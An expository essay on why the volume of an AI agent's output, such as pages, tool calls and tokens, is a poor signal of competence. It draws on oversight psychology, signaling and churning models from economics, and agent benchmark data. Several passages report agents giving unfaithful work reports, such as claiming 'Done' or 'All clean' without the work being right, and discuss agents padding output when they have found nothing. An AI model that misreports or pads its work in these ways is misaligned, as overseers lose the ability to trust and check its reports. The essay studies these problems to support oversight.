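# Activity volume as a misleading signal of AI agents' competence

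## What agents produce and how overseers judge it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person and pursues it through many actions, such as searching the web, opening files, running code and writing documents. One request can produce a long report, hundreds of recorded actions and a running commentary faster than a person could read them. Someone still has to decide whether the work is good enough to use, and its quantity is its most visible feature. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each studied part of how quantity relates to competence and how it affects reviewers' judgement.

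Some companies have rewarded quantity outright. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, described leaderboards at companies such as Meta and Amazon that ranked employees by their use of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Employees set bots to useless tasks to climb the rankings, and the companies soon dropped the tracking. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, objects that a token count measures only what goes into the work and that anyone can inflate it. The employees had a motive to inflate their counts, but a long output is harder to interpret when nobody has asked the agent for volume.

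### A search for three suppliers

Suppose the purchasing manager of a food company asks an agent to find three suppliers of packaging film that meet five requirements: a food-contact certificate, delivery within three weeks, acceptance of orders under half a tonne, a price below a stated ceiling, and production in the EU. The agent makes 400 tool calls (single actions taken through software, such as searches, file edits or commands) and returns a 30-page report with company profiles, price tables and three recommendations. But it took "production in the EU" to mean that the company has its registered office there, and two of the three recommended firms import their film.

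The agent made this mistake early, and every later search for a registered office was competent but checked the wrong condition. The report may well contain forty correct registration numbers, but another 400 calls of the same kind would not correct the error.

Agents often misread requests in real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had misinterpreted the request in 27% of these episodes and broken an explicit constraint in 38%. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left a consequential gap in the instructions and the agent had filled it plausibly but wrongly. For example, one developer wanted numbered pages but got a list that scrolled endlessly. These percentages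 cover only failures that developers noticed and complained about, so they don't measure how often agents fail overall.

The manager in this example is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent works. Whoever checks the work is the overseer. That may be the manager again, or a colleague, or a second AI model that grades the output of the first. (Economists use "agent" more widely, for anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as an employee or a fund manager.)

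Besides the report itself, an overseer may have up to three records: a log, a trace and a self-report. The software that runs the agent keeps the log, which lists each tool call as it happens. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) emphasize that the agent does not write the log, so they can use it to check the text that the agent does write. The trace is the account of steps and reasoning shown to the overseer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe it as including planned steps, descriptions of actions and the motives for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. Much of that is generated text, so a trace can differ from the log, and people miss small errors in it. One of their participants read in a trace that an agent had put three items in a shopping cart, and believed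 it, when the cart held two. The self-report is the agent's closing message about what it did and what resulted.

For the supplier search, the log would hold 400 entries, including queries to company registers. The trace might compress dozens of those queries into a line such as "checking EU status of candidates". The self-report might be half a page long and contain the sentence "all five requirements verified for all three suppliers". An overseer could learn only from the log that the agent had looked up offices and never factories. Self-reports tend to give little detail, and those that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied referred to about one action in eleven.

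It is seldom practical for overseers to read everything that agents produce. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to name the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages before answering, and an overseer would have had to read 7,230 words to follow how they reached their answer.

### What comes along with volume

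Activity volume is a count of visible work, such as words, reports, trades, tool calls and commits (saved changes to code). For the supplier search, it is 30 pages and 400 tool calls. Several other things that usually accompany high volume may also impress an overseer.

Fluency, detail and time spent are all different from volume of activity. Clean, well-organised prose is easy to read at any length, but fluency may have little to do with substance. *LLM or Human?* (2026), reviewing earlier studies of AI-assisted writing, reports that language models improve grammar and fluency but may reduce depth or originality. A two-page profile of a supplier can be filled with generalities, or it can include details such as the address of the plant and the number of the food-contact certificate. An overseer has good reason to value such details because somebody can check them. Time spent need not follow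 volume either, because an agent stuck on a broken website can make many calls in minutes, while one slow calculation counts as a single call.

Claims of having verified something deserve particular care because even a very short one can completely change an overseer's judgment. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared what coding agents claimed with what their records showed. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user cared about (a proposal to merge changes into a project) had not received the work. In another, an agent ran a code checker and kept only a summary line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean", but the line showed only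 that a check had run, and later validation found a formatting error. Both agents had done real work. Yang and colleagues conclude that succeeding at a task and reporting it faithfully are separate properties, and that evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

Any study of volume has to account for other differences that come with length, such as the amount of evidence. Suppose people trust a 30-page supplier report more than a three-page one. Their reaction may be sensible if the longer report gives more evidence for each supplier, but not if it repeats the same evidence ten times. Researchers can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that people trusted the longer report more.

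Two recent experiments show how hard it is to separate the effect of an answer's length from the effects of its other features. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compares brief with extensive AI reasoning. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model write three alternative reasons for a decision, each in its own paragraph, as a first-person narrative. For the brief version, they had it extract the first minimal line of reasoning from the same text. The extensive version therefore had more words, more reasons and a different style, any of which could explain a gain in trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) examines how trust changes when a chatbot is warm or tailors its answers to the user's background. Tailoring made the answers longer. The researchers added answer length to their statistical model and found that it did not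 predict the change in participants' confidence, but they concede that this cannot separate the effect of length from that of the tailoring that produced it.

Adding words that carry no new information isolates the effect of length better than comparing texts in which length and content increase together. It doesn't isolate length completely, because padding also makes a text slower to read and its useful parts harder to find. Agents rarely produce pure padding, so the second comparison may be closer to what overseers see at work, but it leaves unclear whether length or content affected their judgments.

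### Three questions

Researchers can test whether volume predicts competence without involving an overseer, by comparing how much agents did with how well the work turned out. To test whether volume raises trust, they need to vary the amount of work while keeping its quality constant, and measure what overseers believe. Testing whether volume weakens checking requires measuring what overseers do and which errors they catch, regardless of what they believe.

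Whether the volume of an agent's work predicts its quality, whether it impresses the overseer, and whether it makes errors harder to find are separate questions, though people often assume that a yes to one settles the rest. Longer supplier searches might be better on average because they cover more companies, and the manager would then be right to give them some extra credit. She could still run out of patience before page 22, where the word "registered" reveals the misreading. Or volume might predict nothing and still impress her, without making her checking any worse, because she always tests each of the five requirements against the suppliers' own documents. A bloated report could also make her suspicious and make the error harder for her to find.

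Overseers can judge an agent's competence by its answer or by its procedure, and the two judgements can differ. Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that used agents to analyse how fruit flies moved when a light went on and off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. One agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the output. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong." Any correlation between the quality of runs and their length therefore also depends on whether overseers grade the answer or the procedure.

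### Trust, automation bias and complacency

Most of the terms for describing an overseer's state of mind come from research on older kinds of automation. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliably the system performs. A manager who based trust on page count would be badly calibrated if sound and flawed searches both produced about 30 pages. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which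 they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. They cite a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of those pilots, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. They consider complacency, which means becoming less watchful of a system that seems to work, close to the weak form. Passi and Singh argue that complacency makes highly reliable agents harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

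Jovchevski and colleagues speak of bias only where the contrary evidence was accessible, and they would exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. This matters for long reports, because a manager with ten minutes to review 30 pages and 400 log entries may miss the misread requirement without being biased. Urging her to be more sceptical would then do little good, since she needs more time.

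### Seeing better and being more lenient

An overseer who accepts more work may have become worse at spotting flaws or more willing to approve work. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. In the invented example below, three overseers each review the same 200 supplier reports, of which 100 are sound and 100 contain a misread requirement.

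| Overseer | Flawed: rejected | Flawed: accepted | Sound: rejected | Sound: accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 31 | 69 | 7 | 93 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 85 | 15 | 15 | 85 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The theory assumes that every report gives the overseer some impression of how suspect it is. Flawed reports look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the share of flawed reports that an overseer rejects and F for the share of sound reports rejected:

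d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For Anna, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5, which gives a d' of 1.0 and a c of 0. For Ben, the values are about −0.5 and −1.5, which gives the same d' of 1.0 but a c of 1.0. A higher c means someone is more reluctant to reject.

Ben catches fewer than half as many flawed reports as Anna only because he is more lenient. He tells flawed reports from sound ones just as well as she does. Carla tells them apart better than Anna, rejecting more of the flawed reports and fewer of the sound ones.

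The percentage of correct decisions can hide all of this. On the 200 reports, Carla is right 85% of the time and Ben 62%. If only one report in ten were flawed, which may be more realistic for a fairly good agent, Carla would still get 85% right, but Ben would get 87%, because most reports would be sound and he passes nearly everything. He would still accept 69 of every 100 flawed reports.

A researcher faces the same problem if she shows people only flawed reports and finds that they accept more of the long ones. Length may have made the flaws harder to see, which would lower d', or it may have made people more inclined to accept any report, which would raise c. Without sound reports, she can't calculate F or tell which happened. The two problems need different remedies. Telling Ben to be stricter would catch more misread requirements, but he would also send back more good work. A display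 that put "production in the EU" next to the evidence for it might help him tell the two apart.

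## Economic models of agents who are judged by their activity

A long report is evidence that an agent is competent only if competent agents write long reports more often than incompetent ones do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much the report should count. Suppose a principal thinks an agent is as likely to be competent as not. Competent agents turn out a high volume of work with probability 0.8, and incompetent ones with probability 0.4. Once the principal has seen a high volume, the probability that the agent is competent is

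(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

Suppose output becomes so easy to produce that incompetent agents also produce a high volume with probability 0.8. The same calculation then puts the probability that a high-volume agent is competent at 0.5, the principal's starting estimate. If incompetent agents pad their work and reach 0.9, high volume slightly lowers that estimate.

| Chance that an incompetent agent is prolific | Belief in competence after high volume | Belief in competence after low volume |
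|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

In the last row, a short report is as good a sign as a long report is in the first row. A long report in the last row does little harm to the agent's standing, because nearly every agent writes one.

A principal who learned to interpret volume under the conditions in the first row, and still interprets it the same way under those in the last, will put the probability that the agent is competent at 0.67 when it should be 0.47. The error grows with more reports. After three long reports, each treated as separate evidence, the principal's estimate would be 0.89 when it should be 0.41.

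### Costly signals

Economists have a standard explanation for why output stops being informative when it is easy to produce. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers could learn which applicants are productive when they can see only things like education. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second only 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

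Reaching y* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, and it costs less productive workers y* and more productive workers half that. If y* lies between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile, so employers correctly infer who is more productive. This holds even if education teaches workers nothing. But if a unit of education cost both groups the same, no value of y* could separate them, because both groups would make the same choice.

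A language model uses about as much computing power to write a page of confident error as a page of sound analysis, so the length of a report fails Spence's condition that a signal be harder for less able agents to produce. Activity volume may once have met this condition. If weak agents used to crash after twenty tool calls, getting through 400 was evidence of competence. Some parts of a report may also still meet it. For example, if somebody checks the certificate number in a report, an agent that has found the certificate can supply the correct number much more easily than one that has not.

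### Trading for the sake of a bonus

Fund management gave economists a case in which clients see a lot of activity and very little of the reasons for it. Dow and Gorton (1997), in *Noise Trading, Delegated Portfolio Management, and Economic Welfare*, built a model in which fund managers trade without any reason to prefer one share to another, although everybody in the model is rational. (The fund manager is the agent here, in the economist's sense.)

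In Dow and Gorton's model, a client hires a fund manager who may or may not be good at picking shares. A good manager looks for mispriced shares but sometimes finds none, and it is then best to keep the existing portfolio. The client sees only that no trade took place, and cannot tell whether the manager was, in their terms, "actively doing nothing" (searched hard and found nothing worth buying) or "simply doing nothing" (did not search at all).

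The client has to offer a contract without knowing whether an inactive fund manager has no talent, has stopped searching, or has searched and found nothing. Dow and Gorton explain in a 1994 version of the paper that a contract that rewards inactivity may attract people with no talent, or give talented ones a reason to stop searching. Limited liability also prevents the client from punishing a fund manager for a trade that turns out badly. The client may therefore have to offer a contract that pays only for successful trades. Under that contract, a fund manager who has found nothing can make no trade and earn nothing, or buy a share at random and earn a bonus if the price happens to rise. Dow and Gorton call the random purchase noise trade, or churning.

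Scotti (2009) points out in *Asset Delegation, Career Concerns and Trade Volume* that the contract screens out uninformed fund managers, leaving only good ones to trade. These good managers sometimes churn, so churning in this model is not a sign of incompetence.

An invented example shows how much this might cost. A client pays a fund manager only for profitable trades, at $100 each. In 60 of 100 months, the manager finds a mispriced share and trades it, gaining the client $1,000 each time. In each of the other 40 months, the manager can make no trade or make a random one, which is equally likely to gain or lose $1,000. Every trade also costs the client $20.

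| What the fund manager does | Trades | Gain before costs | Trading costs | Bonuses | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades only when informed | 60 | $60,000 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $52,800 |
| Trades every month | 100 | $60,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $50,000 |

The client sees 100 trades, of which about 80 make money, and cannot tell that 20 of those were luck. The random trades cost the client $2,800, of which $2,000 goes to the fund manager. Hiring the fund manager is still worthwhile, so a client who fully understood this might accept the random trades.

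Others in the market can gain from churning. Dow and Gorton's model includes hedgers, who trade to protect themselves against a risk and have no special information. When managed funds earn less, hedgers earn more, so hedging becomes less expensive and they do more of it. The extra trade lets an informed fund manager invest larger sums. If those sums are large enough, the manager also gains, despite a smaller percentage return. Dow and Gorton show that churning can therefore benefit everyone, including the clients. Padded reports probably have no equivalent, since nobody gains from a useless page except perhaps the company that sells the tokens.

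The argument depends heavily on the client's inability to reward inactivity. In the invented example, a random trade earns the fund manager $50 on average. If the client paid slightly more than $50 for every month without a trade, a fund manager who is indifferent to risk would stop gambling. The client would pay about $2,000 and save the $2,800 that random trades cost. People without talent could collect these payments, but they could already expect about as much from gambling. Dow and Gorton state their result only for cases in which the client cannot reward inactivity. *Delegated Portfolio Management, No Churning, and Relative Performance-Based Incentive/Sorting Schemes* (Bhattacharya, 1999) shows that the best contract need not lead to churning, even with limited liability.

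Clients have some reason to distrust a fund manager who reports finding nothing. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter consider managers who may skimp on research and then pretend that it gave a neutral result. If the client has no credible way to learn what the research showed, the contract may need an extra reward for reporting extreme findings.

The supplier search could also find no firm that meets all five requirements, in which case the best possible report is one sentence long. An agent that gave up after five searches could send the purchasing manager the same sentence. She is better placed than the fund's client because she could see in the log whether the agent had made five calls or 400. But if she accepts an empty answer whenever the log is long, an agent can get one accepted by making pointless calls, so she would also have to look at what the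 agent searched for.

### Trading for the sake of a reputation

Clients in Dow and Gorton's model pay only for profitable trades. *A theory of noise trading in securities markets* (Trueman, 1988) describes an earlier model in which investors also take frequent trading as a sign of ability. Better fund managers obtain private information more often, so they have more occasions to trade, and investors can observe the trades but not the information. A manager's pay depends partly on results and partly on investors' beliefs about the manager's ability. A manager with no information may therefore trade at random if the gain in reputation outweighs the expected loss.

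Without the concern for reputation, Trueman's uninformed fund managers would have no reason to churn. Dow and Gorton's would still churn, because their model has only one round of trading and the bonus is in the contract. The two models also differ in what clients can infer from volume. Trueman's investors are right to think better of a frequent trader, though by less than if nobody churned. In the Bayes example, churning might raise the probability that an incompetent agent shows high volume from 0.4 to 0.6, which would lower the probability that a high-volume agent is competent from 0.67 to 0.57.

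*Financial equilibrium with career concerns* (Dasgupta and Prat, 2006) shows that fund managers can be compelled to trade even when their trading volume reveals nothing about their competence. In the model, investors see a manager's return in the first period and then decide whether to keep the manager for a second. Some managers know what the share they trade will be worth, and the rest know nothing. For example, 20 of 80 new managers might be informed. All 80 trade. The 20 informed managers trade correctly, and about 30 of the other 60 guess correctly. Investors keep those 50, of whom 40% are informed, compared with 25% at the start.

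Every fund manager has traded, so the investors learn something from the results but nothing from the number of trades. Yet an uninformed fund manager who didn't trade would reveal their lack of information and lose their job. In this equilibrium, an average return from not trading is as damaging as a loss. Without the threat of replacement, only the 20 informed fund managers would trade, so the threat has quadrupled the number of trades. The relative increase is largest when few fund managers are informed. An AI agent that returns two pages when all its competitors return thirty may be in a similar position, even if the principal is no longer impressed by thirty pages.

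The result depends on the investor's freedom to switch fund managers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Trading Volume with Career Concerns*, Dasgupta and Prat (2003) found that churning disappears when the investor and manager can sign a contract for both periods, because the investor can then promise not to replace a manager who does not trade.

Uninformed fund managers may copy the size of informed managers' trades as well as their number. In Scotti's model, informed managers place larger orders when they learn that a share is worth much more or much less than usual. Uninformed managers imitate them and so trade larger amounts in riskier shares. An AI agent that behaved similarly would write the most where a competent agent would have the most to say, so it would be hard to tell the two apart by the length of their reports.

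Evidence from real markets fits these models but doesn't establish them. Dow and Gorton note that turnover on the New York Stock Exchange was 48% in 1992, which seemed to them too high for ordinary trading motives to explain. They found that institutional ownership helped to explain turnover even after accounting for commission costs, and they describe this as suggestive of a causal link. But other economists explain heavy trading by overconfidence, and an overconfident fund manager would trade too much even without considering the client.

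### Paying for what is easy to count

A principal can also get too much volume from people whose ability is not in doubt. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who has to divide attention among several tasks, or among several aspects of one task. If a factory's output is easy to count but its quality is hard to measure, paying by the piece may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

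Suppose a human researcher both writes supplier profiles and verifies them, and the principal can count the profiles but cannot observe the verification. For a researcher who is indifferent to risk, and who will do some of each task, the best rate of pay for writing is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on writing and on verifying, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the researcher's cost of effort, is the amount of effort the researcher withdraws from verifying for each unit added to writing. If another hour of writing is worth $30, another hour of verifying is worth $50, and each extra hour of writing takes 0.6 hours away from verifying, the best bonus is $30 − $50 × 0.6 = $0. If it takes 0.8 hours away, the best bonus is −$10, so the principal should charge the researcher for writing more. For a risk-averse researcher,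 the full formula also moves the rate closer to zero as the measure of output becomes noisier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for work that is worthless without its unmeasured part. They assume that time on either part is equally tiring and that people will do some work without a bonus. The principal then does best to pay a fixed wage and ask workers to divide their time sensibly between the two parts, because any bonus for the measured part would draw all their attention to it. This holds even if workers are indifferent to risk.

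They use related reasoning to explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also recommend dividing jobs so that one worker has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. In the supplier search, one agent would collect candidates and another would verify them. The principal could then set the collector a target for the number of firms without drawing effort away from verification. The verifier's work would still be hard to measure, so judging it by the number of verifications completed would bring the problem back.

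### An hour to review ten items or sixty

The overseer's attention is also limited, and more output leaves less of it for each item. Suppose an overseer has an hour to review supplier profiles, each with a 10% chance of containing an error, and divides the hour equally among them. If a profile contains an error, m minutes of reading reveal it with probability 1 − e^(−m/4), so the first minutes are the most productive.

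| Report | Expected errors | Minutes for each profile | Chance of finding an error | Expected errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 profiles | 1 | 6 | 78% | 0.2 |
| 60 profiles | 6 | 1 | 22% | 4.7 |
| 10 profiles, padded to six times the length | 1 | 6, of which 1 on substance | 22% | 0.8 |

With six times as many profiles, the overseer misses about 21 times as many errors, because there are more errors to find and less time to find each one. The padded report contains the same single error as the short one, but the overseer is more than three times as likely to miss it.

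The 60 profiles may be worth the risk. About 54 are sound, compared with nine in the short report, and a buyer who will later visit every factory can tolerate a few mistakes. But the agent's error rate would have to fall from 10% to 2.9% for a profile in the long report to be as safe after review as one in the short report. Reading ten of the 60 carefully and accepting the rest unread would miss 5.2 errors, slightly more than skimming them all. Reading ten and discarding the other 50 would bring the number back to 0.2.

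These figures depend on the assumed curve. If a program can look up each certificate number in a second, detection hardly falls as the number of profiles rises. The overseer needs to notice an error only once if it recurs in every profile, as it did when the agent confused registered offices with factories. Under the assumed formula, an hour of reading would almost certainly reveal that error in either report. But if finding out where a firm makes its film takes five uninterrupted minutes, an overseer who gives each profile one minute will never discover the error.

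### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The principals in these models are not fooled. Dow and Gorton's client knows that some trades are random, and Dasgupta and Prat's investors know that everyone trades. In models of this kind, volume can mislead principals about an agent's competence only while they misjudge how little effort it takes to produce. That misjudgement may take longer to correct with AI agents than with funds. People learned what a 30-page report means from colleagues who needed a week to write one, and such a report now takes far less effort. A fund's client also sees returns regularly, whereas the purchasing manager may not discover for a year that her supplier imports its film. The arithmetic of the review hour applies even without this misjudgement, because an overseer who knows exactly how little volume is worth still has only 60 minutes.

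AI agents earn no fees and have no careers to protect, but developers train them partly on scores that people or other models give their answers. This training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If raters prefer a confident list of three suppliers to an honest statement that none qualifies, training would reward activity as the contract that pays only for trades does. Whether raters favour longer answers is an empirical question. The companies that sell agents have something like a career to protect, since customers can switch to a competitor.

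Limited liability fits the user's position well, because the agent loses nothing when the supplier turns out to be wrong. It fits training less well, because a developer can give a wrong answer a very low score. The developer can also give partial credit to an agent that searched properly and reported finding nothing, much like the $50 payment for a month without trades, but too much credit would teach the agent to give up early.

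In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker tires, so doing more of one task means doing less of another. An AI agent does not tire, and with a larger computing budget it could both write and verify more. But the two tasks still compete when the budget is fixed, or when training rewards only what the raters can see.

The fund managers who churn in these models know that they have no information. An AI agent may pad a report when it has found nothing, and the models describe that case fairly well. But the agent in the supplier search had misread a requirement without knowing it, so changing its reward for long reports would not have corrected its mistake.

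## Whether more activity goes with better results

A principal can use Bayes' rule to weigh a long report only if she knows how often good work and bad work each produce one. Benchmarks for AI agents can supply those figures because they record each step of a run and then test the result. Trading accounts are also useful because they show how often someone traded and what they earned.

Much of the evidence on agents comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and automated tests check whether its fix works. Human annotators checked 500 of these tasks to make a subset called SWE-bench Verified.

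### Failed runs are usually longer

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, counted the steps that three coding agents took, treating each thought, action and result as a step. These are their averages for SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Steps when solved | Steps when failed | Failed runs longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 265 of 493 | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |
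| SWE-agent | 333 of 500 | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | 191 of 346 | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |

Failed runs were longer than successful ones for every agent, but no single number of steps would work as a warning for all three. SWE-agent, which solved the most tasks, took more steps on average when it succeeded than OpenHands did when it failed.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed successive versions of a coding agent's framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The agent averaged 7.2 tool calls and about 259,000 tokens on tasks it solved, and 12.95 calls and about 698,000 tokens on tasks it didn't. The researchers suggest that the agent recognises a correct fix quickly, but gets stuck editing, testing and rereading on a failing task. The gap in tokens is wider than the gap in calls partly because the framework resends the whole conversation to the model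 at every turn, so each turn uses more tokens than the last.

Failed runs also tend to be longer outside coding. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) collected 1,000 runs on tasks from four other benchmarks, and in three of them failed runs were longer than successful ones. The exception was BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. In more open-ended tasks, a failing agent can keep exploring, which makes the run longer.

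### Hard tasks cause both long runs and failures

Long runs could fail more often even if the extra work always helped, because a difficult task makes an agent work longer and also makes it more likely to fail. These figures alone therefore don't show that a principal should distrust long runs. In the invented example below, an agent makes 100 runs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones.

| Tasks | Short runs solved | Long runs solved |
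|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs succeed more often than short ones by ten percentage points on both easy and hard tasks. Overall, they succeed less often by 26 points because most long runs are on hard tasks. A researcher who compared solved and failed runs without accounting for difficulty would find that 64% of the failures were long, compared with 38% of the successes.

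Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its own successful runs, by 14% to 112% depending on the agent. This was true of both the agent that solved 79% of the tasks and the one that solved 15%. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve.

They then compared different agents on the same task, which holds difficulty constant. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

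That reversal doesn't prove that extra steps help, because the comparison is between different agents. If a strong agent always took 50 steps and a weak one always took 35, solved runs would be longer on average, but making the weak agent take another 15 steps might achieve nothing. Mehtiyev and Assunção also had only one run of each agent on each task, so they couldn't compare an agent's long and short attempts at the same bug.

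An overseer also may not know how hard a task was for the agent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' token use on SWE-bench Verified with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need. The two were only modestly related (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On about 7% of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than they did on the average task expected to take over an hour. If the purchasing manager sees 400 tool calls for a search she thought was easy, she can't tell whether the agent struggled, was thorough or found the search harder than she would have.

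### The same agent on the same task

Bai and colleagues also ran each of eight models four times on every task, using the same framework, and ranked each set of four runs by cost. This removes differences in task difficulty and agent. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and much of the extra cost came from agents viewing and editing the same files again.

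A very short run may be a slightly bad sign, but length beyond that point is a poor guide to results. Even this comparison can't establish how giving an agent more computation would affect its results, because the agent decided when to stop, and a run that goes wrong early may use more computation as a result. A direct test would randomly assign larger and smaller computation budgets to runs on the same tasks.

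There is a good reason to expect larger budgets to help in some cases. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task and makes four independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the successful one. Tests may do that for code. In the supplier search, if four attempts all misread "production in the EU", they would not be independent, and the agent's own checks would not show which supplier list was right. Bai and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning did not improve accuracy, and mention that it can amplify distractions.

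In Bai and colleagues' data, more expensive models generally solved more tasks, with large exceptions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low cost, while Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy. The models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The increase was under half a million tokens per task for the two GPT models and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect when to give up on a task.

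### What else makes a run long

How much an agent does depends partly on the instructions it receives. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) kept the model fixed and changed the description of the task. Cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%, with an increase on every task measured. Because the model stayed the same, the longer log reflects how the request was written.

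Activity counts also depend on the unit counted. *DeployBench* (2026) had agents install and run software from research papers. Grok-4.20 averaged only 10.4 commands per task, but these chained together 115.3 separate operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro took the most steps, about 58 each, but did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which took 44.5 and succeeded on 51% of tasks.

Token counts are no more reliable as a measure. In a review of earlier work, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) notes that most of the tokens a coding agent uses are material it rereads. In one experiment covered by the review, removing 38.4% of the tokens in the tools' output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

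Runs of similar length can also contain very different work. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that needed a one-line fix. Two agents attempted it using the same agent framework with different models. One solved the task in 37 steps. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and tested it several times. The other failed after 36 steps, having made edits that produced 28 syntax errors and never run the project's tests.

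Among the 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). An overseer could check a log for both. Neither is fully reliable, though, since one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing, and stronger models may simply happen to read more before editing.

Careful work also doesn't help much when an agent tries to fix the wrong thing. All 19 agents failed on 12 tasks, even though each task needed a change of ten lines or fewer in one file. One was a bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution. It then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone reopened the chart. The fix was three lines in the code that saves charts. The best agent found the right file and understood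 the doubling, but over 61 steps it edited four other files to try to stop the doubling on screen. In all 12 cases, the best agents had found the file that needed fixing, and their fixes passed the tests they had written.

### Households that trade more earn less

Trading partly avoids the problem of difficulty, since everyone who buys shares in a given year faces the same market. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. They compared how actively each household traded with its returns after trading costs. The average household turned over 75% of its portfolio each year.

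| | Annual return | $10,000 after six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 17.9% | $26,900 |
| Average household | 16.4% | $24,900 |
| Households that traded most | 11.4% | $19,100 |

The average household also favoured small, cheap and volatile shares, which did well in those years. In *The Lure of Trading?*, a digest of the study for investors, LeCompte reports that after adjustment for this preference, the average household lagged the market by 3.7% a year and the most active fifth by 10.3%.

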